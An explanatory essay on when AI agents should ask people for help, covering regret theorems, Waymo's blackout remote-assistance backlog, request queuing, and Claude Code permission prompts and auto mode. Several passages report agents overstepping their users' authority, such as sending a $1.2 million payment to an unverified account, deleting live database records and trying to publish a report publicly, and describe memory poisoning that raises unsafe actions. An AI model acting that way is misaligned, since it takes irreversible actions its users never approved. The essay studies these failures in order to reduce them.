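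μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the supervisor's chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, minus the agent's. Each of these is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, the μ values, so an agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. Standard guarantees require only the average loss per round to fall towards zero, so the total can keep growing. Here, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must fall towards zero as T increases. The agent never observes the μ values, because surviving a round doesn't reveal how dangerous it was, so it learns only from the supervisor's answers.

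The first theorem shows that for any agent that asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds, there are environments where the regret approaches 1. In these environments, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the supervisor would certainly avoid.

To see how the proof works, suppose a robot must go down 10,000 ramps and may ask for help 100 times. Each ramp has a random slope between 0 and 1, and the robot can go down forwards or backwards. The range of slopes is split into 200 equal bands, and in each band a coin toss has decided which direction is perfectly safe. The other direction carries a risk of a fatal fall that rises from zero at the edges of the band to 1 in 400 in the middle, averaging 1 in 800.

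The supervisor knows the safe direction in every band. The robot's 100 questions can cover at most 100 bands, and an answer about one band gives no information about the others. That leaves about 5,000 ramps in bands where the robot has to guess, and it guesses wrong on about 2,500 of them. Its chance of surviving them all is roughly (1 − 1/800)^2,500, or less than 5 percent.

Now suppose there are a million ramps, 1,000 questions and 2,000 bands. The robot asks about 0.1 percent of ramps instead of 1 percent. Each wrong guess is a tenth as dangerous, because the risk can't rise as much within a narrower band. But the robot makes a hundred times as many wrong guesses, so it has practically no chance of surviving.

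### When requests can safely become rare

The robot fails because the safe direction can change any number of times as ramps get steeper. A real supervisor may follow a simpler rule, such as going backwards on every ramp steeper than some cut-off. Each answer then narrows the possible range for the cut-off, so the robot can learn about ramps it has never asked about.

The VC dimension measures this kind of simplicity. When there are two possible actions, it is the largest number of situations for which a class of policies contains every combination of actions. The cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them sends the robot backwards on a gentle ramp and forwards on a steep one. The rules for 200 independent bands have a VC dimension of 200.

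Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of requests can both fall towards zero if the supervisor's policy comes from a known class with a finite VC dimension and situations are not too concentrated on particular values. The result also holds when an opponent chooses the situations, if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best possible learner.

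They also assume local generalization, meaning that knowledge carries over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation x and takes the action that the supervisor chose in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the supervisor's by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is now a constant that limits how quickly the danger can change, not the loss in the cost rule. If L is 1, using an answer about a slope of 0.50 on a slope of 0.51 adds at most one percentage point of risk. The banded ramps satisfy this condition, so it isn't enough by itself. A simple class of policies isn't enough either, because a single mistake could then be certain to cause a catastrophe.

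The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. Occasionally, at random, it asks the supervisor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen differently. In other rounds, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights. Before taking the action that policy proposes, it finds the nearest stored situation in which the supervisor chose the same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the supervisor, follows the answer and stores it. The weights limit how often the agent differs from the supervisor, and the distance check limits how dangerous each difference can be.

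The permitted distance is smaller for an agent that will run longer. With one feature, such as slope, it is 0.01 for 1,000 rounds and 0.0001 for a million. An agent that will run longer may therefore ask more questions in total, but in a smaller share of rounds.

That share falls slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the proof limits it to roughly T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. To halve this limit, T must grow 64-fold when n is 1 and more than four trillion-fold when n is 10. The theorem shows that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient, but its guarantee takes effect far too slowly for most practical uses.

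### Doing the task as well as avoiding catastrophe

The 2024 theorem counts only catastrophes, not whether the agent completes its task. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues add a reward and let each action affect later situations. They define regret as the supervisor's total reward minus the agent's, if both start from the same point and there are no resets. If the supervisor would have gone to Heaven but the agent goes to Hell in the first round, the agent's regret over T rounds is T − 1. The average regret per round can therefore approach zero only if the chance of such a mistake does too.

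They prove that an agent can achieve this while asking in an ever smaller share of rounds. They start with a standard algorithm that sees the right action in every round and convert it into one that asks only at random times. Adding the distance check makes the converted algorithm avoid catastrophe, as before. Finally, they show that any algorithm with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the supervisor.

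The proof divides the lost reward into two parts. One part is lost because the agent reaches worse situations than the supervisor would have, and the other because it takes worse actions once there. The agent never observes rewards or risks, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. The safety guarantee therefore covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition is "reaching a situation that the supervisor would have avoided", so the guarantee also limits the first kind of loss. The regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in safety.

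With T rounds and n features, the new limit on the share of rounds with a request is about T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds with one feature and about four million times as many with ten. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples so the agent doesn't have to learn everything from requests.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

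Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already proved related results in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, without measuring the distance between situations. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set level β. It chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected reward across those models.

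The agent asks the supervisor to choose when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. It also asks when the supervisor seems likely to do much better than the agent would. To judge this, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the supervisor from its beliefs, estimates the reward from following that supervisor, and checks whether the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

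Suppose a warehouse robot has never driven off the loading dock. It gives 90 percent probability to an ordinary model of the warehouse and 6 percent to an otherwise identical one in which driving off the dock ends all reward forever. Other models share the last 4 percent. With β = 0.95, the ordinary model's 90 percent is too low, so the robot also considers the second model. Driving off the dock then has a worst-case value of zero, and the robot either chooses another plan or asks for help. With β = 0.85, it would consider only the ordinary model and might drive off.

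The two models make the same predictions until the robot drives off the dock, so no evidence before then can favour one over the other. Cohen and Hutter use this to prove that the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event E, for any event that its class of models can represent. The probability is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the initial probability of the model in which E ends all reward. With w = 0.06, the guarantee is about 98 percent at β = 0.999 but only 17 percent at β = 0.95, because misleading evidence could later push the second model out of the set that the robot considers.

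The designers don't have to list the events in advance, which is a major advantage when they can't foresee every way to fail. But the guarantee covers only events that have never happened, and the agent avoids harmless new events as well as dangerous ones. The method also requires far too much computation unless the set of models is very simple.

In the long run, Cohen and Hutter's agent earns at least as much as the supervisor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. Unlike Plaut and colleagues, Cohen and Hutter can't say how quickly. Their agent can also do better than the supervisor. If the supervisor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent comes to choose the better one more than half the time.

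### If the supervisor is fallible or absent

All these guarantees depend on the supervisor. In both of Plaut and colleagues' theorems, the agent does nearly as well as the supervisor, so the guarantee is weak if the supervisor is only 99.9 percent safe in each round. Cohen and Hutter's theorem still allows the supervisor to cause the catastrophe when the agent asks. They also point out that a supervisor who would never take a dangerous series of actions may fail to recognise one while watching the agent. This is a reason for the agent to ask, because the supervisor then only has to choose a safe action.

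The theorems also assume that an answer always arrives before the agent has to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with nobody to ask. The agent can act, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or abstain, which earns 0. If situations come independently from one fixed source, a cautious agent can still bring its average regret towards zero. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no agent can do this, because there is no safe way to find out where acting would earn more than abstaining. This approach also requires abstaining to be safe, which it isn't for a car in moving traffic.

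### Why the agent has to keep the answers

Requests can safely become rare only if the system can reuse earlier answers. In the ramp example, suppose the robot reuses any stored answer about a slope within 0.01 of the present one and asks otherwise. The stored slopes are then more than 0.01 apart, so only about 100 fit between 0 and 1. Once the robot has stored those, it never has to ask again. It will have asked about roughly 1 percent of the ramps if there are 10,000, or 0.01 percent if there are a million.

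If the robot discarded each answer after using it, it would have to ask on every ramp. If it kept only the latest 20, they would cover at most 40 percent of the slopes, and it would go on asking about at least 60 percent of ramps for ever. A designer could limit its requests, but the robot would then be guessing again. (Over a long life the robot also needs a smaller distance than 0.01, for the reason given earlier, and so has to keep more answers.)

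The agent doesn't have to keep the answers it receives as a list. A retrained policy can hold the same information, and the weights in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm already summarise some of it. But an agent can compress what it has learned only so far. In *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, Peng and Rubinstein (2023) studied an agent that chooses which of n experts to follow each day, against an opponent who sees its past choices. The agent needs memory of roughly √n for its average regret to approach zero. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) shows that learning k tasks in sequence can take about k times the memory of learning one. Neither result involves irreversible mistakes, but an agent that has to avoid such mistakes can't relearn a forgotten answer by trial and error.

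Stored information can also be wrong. In 150 test cases, *StateWise* (2026) changed one record in an agent's memory from correct to incorrect, and the paper's measure of unsafe actions rose from 0 to 42.7 percent. Deleting the record did less harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task.

### When the agent misjudges what is similar

A correct answer can still be dangerous if the agent applies it too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fisac and colleagues gave models minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The model then wrote a note for future sessions, which the researchers gave it in simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In one, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

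Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1 percent of these tasks. With notes, the rates were 66 to 81 percent for Sonnet and 35 to 58 percent for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. Many notes recorded permission for one chore as a general rule. But when the researchers supplied the original conversation instead of notes, the models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 percent of tasks, so more accurate notes would not fully solve the problem.

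In the theorems' terms, the models treated distant situations as near ones. Plaut and colleagues use X-rays to illustrate the same difficulty. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so an answer about one should help with the other. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs a measure of distance that puts the two spots far apart. The algorithm relies on measuring such distances perfectly, which no existing novelty detector can do.

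An agent may also fail to represent the thing that matters. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which agents are meant to reach a coin but can learn the wrong goal during training. Help consistently improved the agents' performance, but those that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

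### What a language-model agent can see before it acts

A software agent could often find the decisive fact by using its tools to look up a record. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling a named passenger's flight reservation. In some runs, two passengers had that name, so the agent had to find out which one the user meant. The researchers varied what the search revealed and measured how often agents went ahead. They report results for 36 earlier models separately from those for three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

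| Matching reservations and what the search returned | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One match, returned | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two matches, only the first returned | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two matches, the first returned with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two matches, the first returned with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two matches, both returned | 20% | 0% |

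When the search gave a count, the newest models always looked up the second reservation and then never cancelled either one. But they had no reason to stop when the search returned a single reservation and no sign of another. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, any agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. Telling it to be more careful makes it ask more often in both. The note had this effect on the newest models, which rarely acted after reading it, even when there was only one reservation.

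Agents may fail to act on a relevant fact they read earlier in a task. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on websites where a fact about a person should have stopped them from confirming an action. When asked whether to proceed, the agents answered "stop" in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks if the fact was on the site record in front of them, but in only 2 to 14 percent if it was in an email they had read several screens earlier. Asking this question before the action reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 percentage points for agents without extended thinking and 12 points for those with it.

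Designers can help agents ask at the right time by improving what the agents see just before they act. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then replaced the search with one that required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. When users were truthful and knew their street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had without the second customer.

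## Sharing a few people among many systems

Even a well-timed request fails if nobody is free to answer it. Companies usually have far fewer supervisors than machines, so several machines may need the same supervisor at once. A threshold for asking for help that suits one system can therefore fail when a whole fleet uses it.

The delivery robot in the earlier examples should ask when its chance of success is below 0.90, assuming that asking takes only 2 minutes. If ten other robots are ahead of it in the queue, it must also wait 20 minutes. If a minute of the robot's time counts the same as a minute of the supervisor's, c rises to 22 and the threshold falls to 0.95 − 22/40 = 0.40. A robot that keeps the old threshold will still join the queue at p = 0.85, where the expected loss is 24 minutes if it asks and 6 if it tries the gap alone.

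A robot's request for help also delays any robots that ask after it. If ten are waiting behind it, its 2 minutes with the supervisor add 20 minutes to their combined wait, which its own calculation leaves out.

These problems stay small when requests come at unrelated times, because the supervisor can usually deal with one before the next arrives. They are worst when a single event causes many systems to request help at once.

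### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. In the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said that the company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, that the cars were set to err on the side of asking, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages.

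In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) reports that traffic signals began to fail around noon but that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m. The cars' requests for human help then rose well above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo had been sending some cars back to depots since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park or recall cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so the trouble came from a minority of crossings.

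Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. Some accounts of the blackout misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an agent. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to give any number, citing trade secrets.

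City officials described the effects on emergency services at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of those cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline had become a second overloaded queue, and its callers were the people who knew which cars were most in the way.

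Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Before Waymo had explained the backlog, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats every car separately.

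Waymo has since changed the cars and its procedures. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and Waymo can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests for confirmation. Waymo describes this as giving the cars extra information, not as training them on the agents' answers, so it will help in the next blackout only if the company learns of the blackout in time.

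At the hearing, Waymo's representatives also described a triage system, more training for hotline staff and better staffing during major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that they wouldn't say how many people the company had added. From 1 July 2026, a state law was due to require a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants federal rules to require backup remote operations as well.

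Waymo cars have been stranded in San Francisco since then, but these incidents don't clearly test the changes, because crowds and floods can strand a car even if an agent answers it at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of cars that got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, including some that ran out of power. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in November when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets.

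### How Waymo's remote assistance works

On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines.

Waymo published these figures while Senator Edward Markey was questioning seven companies about their remote staff. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should still be able to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter to the senator, sent the same day, explains how requests reach its agents.

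No agent watches a particular car. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to a shared pool, and the software assigns the request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that kind of task. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then decides whether to use the advice, and the agent returns to the pool. Waymo says that answers take a matter of seconds on average and that cars settle the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. (A car's right to reject advice is no guarantee against bad advice, as one case involving a school bus shows.)

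A shared pool is efficient in ordinary conditions because a car rarely waits while a suitable agent is idle. If one centre fails, another takes over its work. But when requests surge in one city, cars in other cities wait longer too, unless Waymo reserves some agents for each city.

The blackout removed another advantage of this design. When a car resolves its own request, it shortens the queue without using anyone's time. But according to the filing, cars that had asked for confirmation at dark signals waited for an agent.

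### What the companies would not disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The senator's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public needs the figure to judge the risks.

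The companies gave several reasons in their letters. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that the raw number of requests isn't material to its cars' performance, because the cars resolve so many of them on their own. It added that requests per mile had fallen over time, without saying by how much. May Mobility argued that companies don't count interventions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro warned that disclosing operational details could create security vulnerabilities.

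Motional reported that about 90 percent of its cars' remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that only about 6 percent did by 2026. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. But these are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

Waymo is right that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well a car drives, because a car may ask out of caution and then resolve the question without help. But judging whether 70 agents are enough requires knowing how many requests they receive per minute and how long each one takes. The Markey report focuses more on transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. A two-minute wait for a free agent would be 480 times as long as the 250 milliseconds a signal takes to travel between a Waymo car and an overseas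 agent.

### A queue with assumed figures

The request rates below are assumed, not taken from Waymo, and show how much depends on the actual rate, which is missing. Suppose 70 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 140 requests a minute.

If each of 3,000 cars sends one request every 30 minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute. The staff are busy about 71 percent of the time, and if the requests arrive independently, fewer than 1 in 100 will have to wait. If an event makes every car ask once every 10 minutes, 300 requests arrive each minute, and the backlog at first grows by 160 a minute. The staff fall behind when each car asks more often than about once every 21 minutes, so months of short waits don't show that they could handle such an event.

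The backlog eventually stops growing because a car waiting for an answer sends no further requests. After ten minutes, about 1,000 cars are standing still. Growth stops when 1,600 cars are waiting, since the other 1,400 send only 140 requests a minute. By then, more than half the fleet is stationary and each new request waits about 11 minutes. If the cars then go back to asking once every 30 minutes, the queue takes about 24 minutes to clear.

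On a real street, stationary cars may also hold up others, which then send requests of their own. The event can overload the pool even if it affects only part of the fleet. With 829 cars in a blackout and the other 2,171 each still sending one request every 30 minutes, the 829 will overload the pool if each sends a request more than once every 12 minutes.

To keep up with 300 requests a minute, the company would need at least 150 people on duty. It could instead take cars off the road. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves requests to another centre.

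The company could also make its systems ask for help less readily. Wang, Liu and Wang give the example of OpenTable's customer-service agents, for which the company can adjust the threshold for escalating a case when staff are scarce. That is reasonable if a mistake wastes only a few minutes. But a car that is unsure whether a junction is safe shouldn't cross it just because the queue for help is long, so it needs a minimal risk condition that it can reach without help.

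### Ranking the requests

When a queue does form, Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods introduced in 2022, ranks the robots by priority. It gives each robot a score, which can combine signals such as uncertainty and risk, and assigns the available supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. The supervisors' actions also become training data for a policy that all the robots share, so helping one robot can reduce the requests from all of them.

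Scoring each robot separately can still put them in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues prove this for agents that each lack one fact and can either search records for it or ask a shared person. In their example, the person can answer one question per period, and one search is enough to find a fact if it is in the records. Task A loses 4 units for each period of delay and has a 75 percent chance of finding its fact by searching. Task B loses 1 unit per period and has a 10 percent chance. Task C loses 0.5 units per period and has no chance. The table gives the expected total loss for each choice of which task's question the person answers first.

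| Tasks waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

With only tasks A and B waiting, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. If task C is added, the person should start with B, even though A and B have not changed. The system working on A will probably find the answer itself while the person handles B, which leaves the person free for C. Fixed scores for A and B therefore cannot produce both orders.

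The researchers' own method calculates how much loss sharing adds. For each pair of tasks, it takes the lowest expected loss if both share one person and subtracts the lowest expected loss if each has a person to itself. Suppose the person is free in half of all periods, and two tasks that only the person can help lose 4 and 1 units per period. The person should help the more urgent task first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 units of loss. A central controller uses these differences to estimate the future loss under each plan and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate.

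In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's average cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible. It cost 18 to 31 percent less than simple rules such as always asking, or searching once before asking. A method that made the same calculations but ignored the price of sharing cost only about 1 percent more in these small groups. Including that price mattered more as the groups grew, and with 48 tasks the full method saved 12 percent.

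The researchers also tried the method with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers. When the person was available in only a quarter of periods and searching was expensive, the method saved an average of 11 percent compared with ignoring the price of sharing. The agents searched 3.6 times per group of four tasks and asked 3.0 questions. Without the price, they asked about all four tasks and never searched. Results varied widely across the ten groups tested, but the average was close to the 9 percent the model predicted. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the price made no difference.

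The model treats each agent's search as succeeding or failing independently of the others. In a blackout, every car can be missing the same information, so the searches may all fail together just when the queue is longest.

### Searching before and after asking

For an agent that has nothing else to do, the same model gives two limits on searching, each expressed as a number of failed searches. One limit tells the agent when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching while its question waits. Once it has asked, another search is worthwhile if

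f × (h + wT) > s

where f is the chance that the search succeeds, h is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, T is the expected wait in periods and s is the cost of a search. A successful search saves both the answer and the wait, because the agent can withdraw its question.

Suppose h and w are both 1, T is 2 and s is 0.1. A search is then worth 3f. The agent is at first 60 percent confident that the records contain the fact, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there, so f starts at 0.30. Each failed search lowers that confidence, which lowers f. After four failures, f is 0.043 and another search is worth 0.129, which is still more than s. After five, f is 0.022 and a search is worth only 0.067, so the agent should stop and wait.

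As in the earlier example, how many times the agent should search before asking also depends on how bad it is to interrupt the person, because a successful search at that stage avoids the interruption. If an interruption is as bad as 60 periods of delay, the agent should search six times before asking, which is more than would be worthwhile after asking.

A longer wait makes searching more valuable. If T were 10 instead of 2, the waiting agent should keep searching until seven searches had failed. An agent that knew the length of the queue could therefore search more on its own when people were busy, without guessing at the answer.

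Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the demand on people. In one of the researchers' examples, it reduced the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50 to 75 percent because the agent now asked immediately. This suits a single agent that has its own person to ask, but in a fleet, the extra answers delay help for other agents.

### Predicting whether help will be useful

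Many robots send an alert whenever they stop making progress, even if a person could do nothing to help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an alert policy to account for both how well the robot would do alone and how much a person would help. These correspond to p and q in the cost rule, and the benefit of asking depends on the difference between them.

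The policy learned from records of 134 simulated exploration runs, in which people could help a stuck robot by giving it a new point to head for. Separate parts of the network predicted the robot's progress without help and after an intervention. Training rewarded alerts that led to useful interventions and penalised alerts when the help achieved nothing or the robot recovered on its own. To check that help made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help.

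Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check labels on objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the learned policy and one with a fixed rule. The fixed rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

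| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy sent 37 percent fewer alerts than the fixed rule, and the robot explored 14 percent more ground. People didn't trust the robot more or rate its alerts as more useful, and the robot's recovery after an alert wasn't significantly faster. The alert policy stayed fixed during the trial, so these gains came from better-timed alerts, not from the robot learning to explore.

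Each person supervised only one robot, and Jiang and colleagues leave the case of several robots competing for one person to future work. Fewer alerts should let each person supervise more robots, but better timing doesn't remove the need for spare capacity. In the assumed queue, cutting requests by 37 percent would reduce the surge from 300 a minute to 189, but 70 people could still answer only 140.

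## Getting a sound answer from the person

A supervisor who is available to answer may still answer badly. In most of the examples so far, q, the chance of success with help, has been 0.90 or more. It can be much lower when people approve an agent's actions out of habit or answer a reasonable question wrongly.

### Approving out of habit

Many programming agents ask for permission before they run a command. The benefit of each request, (q − p)L, is then

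(share of commands that are harmful) × (share of harmful commands the person refuses) × L

Suppose one command in 1,000 would destroy ten hours of work, and reading a prompt takes 5 seconds. Someone who refused every harmful command would save an average of 36 seconds per prompt. If they refused only one in ten of the harmful commands, they would save 3.6 seconds per prompt, which is less than the time spent reading it.

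Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how many harmful commands people refuse. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

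The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 percent). Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic built to replace most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

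Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue may explain the drop, but so may differences between testers, since those who approved without reading would have reached 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time. Fatigue can't explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands near the start.

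In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one command in 1,000 were harmful. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to commands. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they prefer another design.

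Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so they don't show that a user wants the agent to make the same decision alone in future. The warning also applies to training, because a model trained on careless approvals could learn that people permit dangerous commands.

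Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers had no stake in the code, so developers protecting their own work might read more carefully. But those developers may also have answered thousands of prompts before, so their catch rate could be higher or lower than 13.6 percent. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

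Anthropic's data from real sessions show the same pattern. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

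### What replaced the prompts

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except where users or administrators had chosen another setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which allowed actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, without a check. It also allowed unchecked edits inside the project folder, which the user could review later.

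A separate classifier model judged the remaining actions in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, it wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The second stage reasoned about each flagged action and reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent, though it also let through some harmful actions that the first had caught. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't lead it to a bad decision.

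The full check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

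*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites AmPermBench, a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority after receiving deliberately ambiguous instructions.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. If no user is present, the program stops. Users can also write rules that require a prompt for particular actions, which apply before the classifier runs. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

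The requests that remain can be more useful than the old prompts. In one session at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The user could then decide where the report should go, which is easier than judging the text of an upload command.

### Fewer decisions, with more information

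A person can approve one plan instead of dozens of single commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to reduce fatigue. It also finds that the most common approval prompts give people the least information, usually just a raw command on one line. Plans and previews of file changes give them much more.

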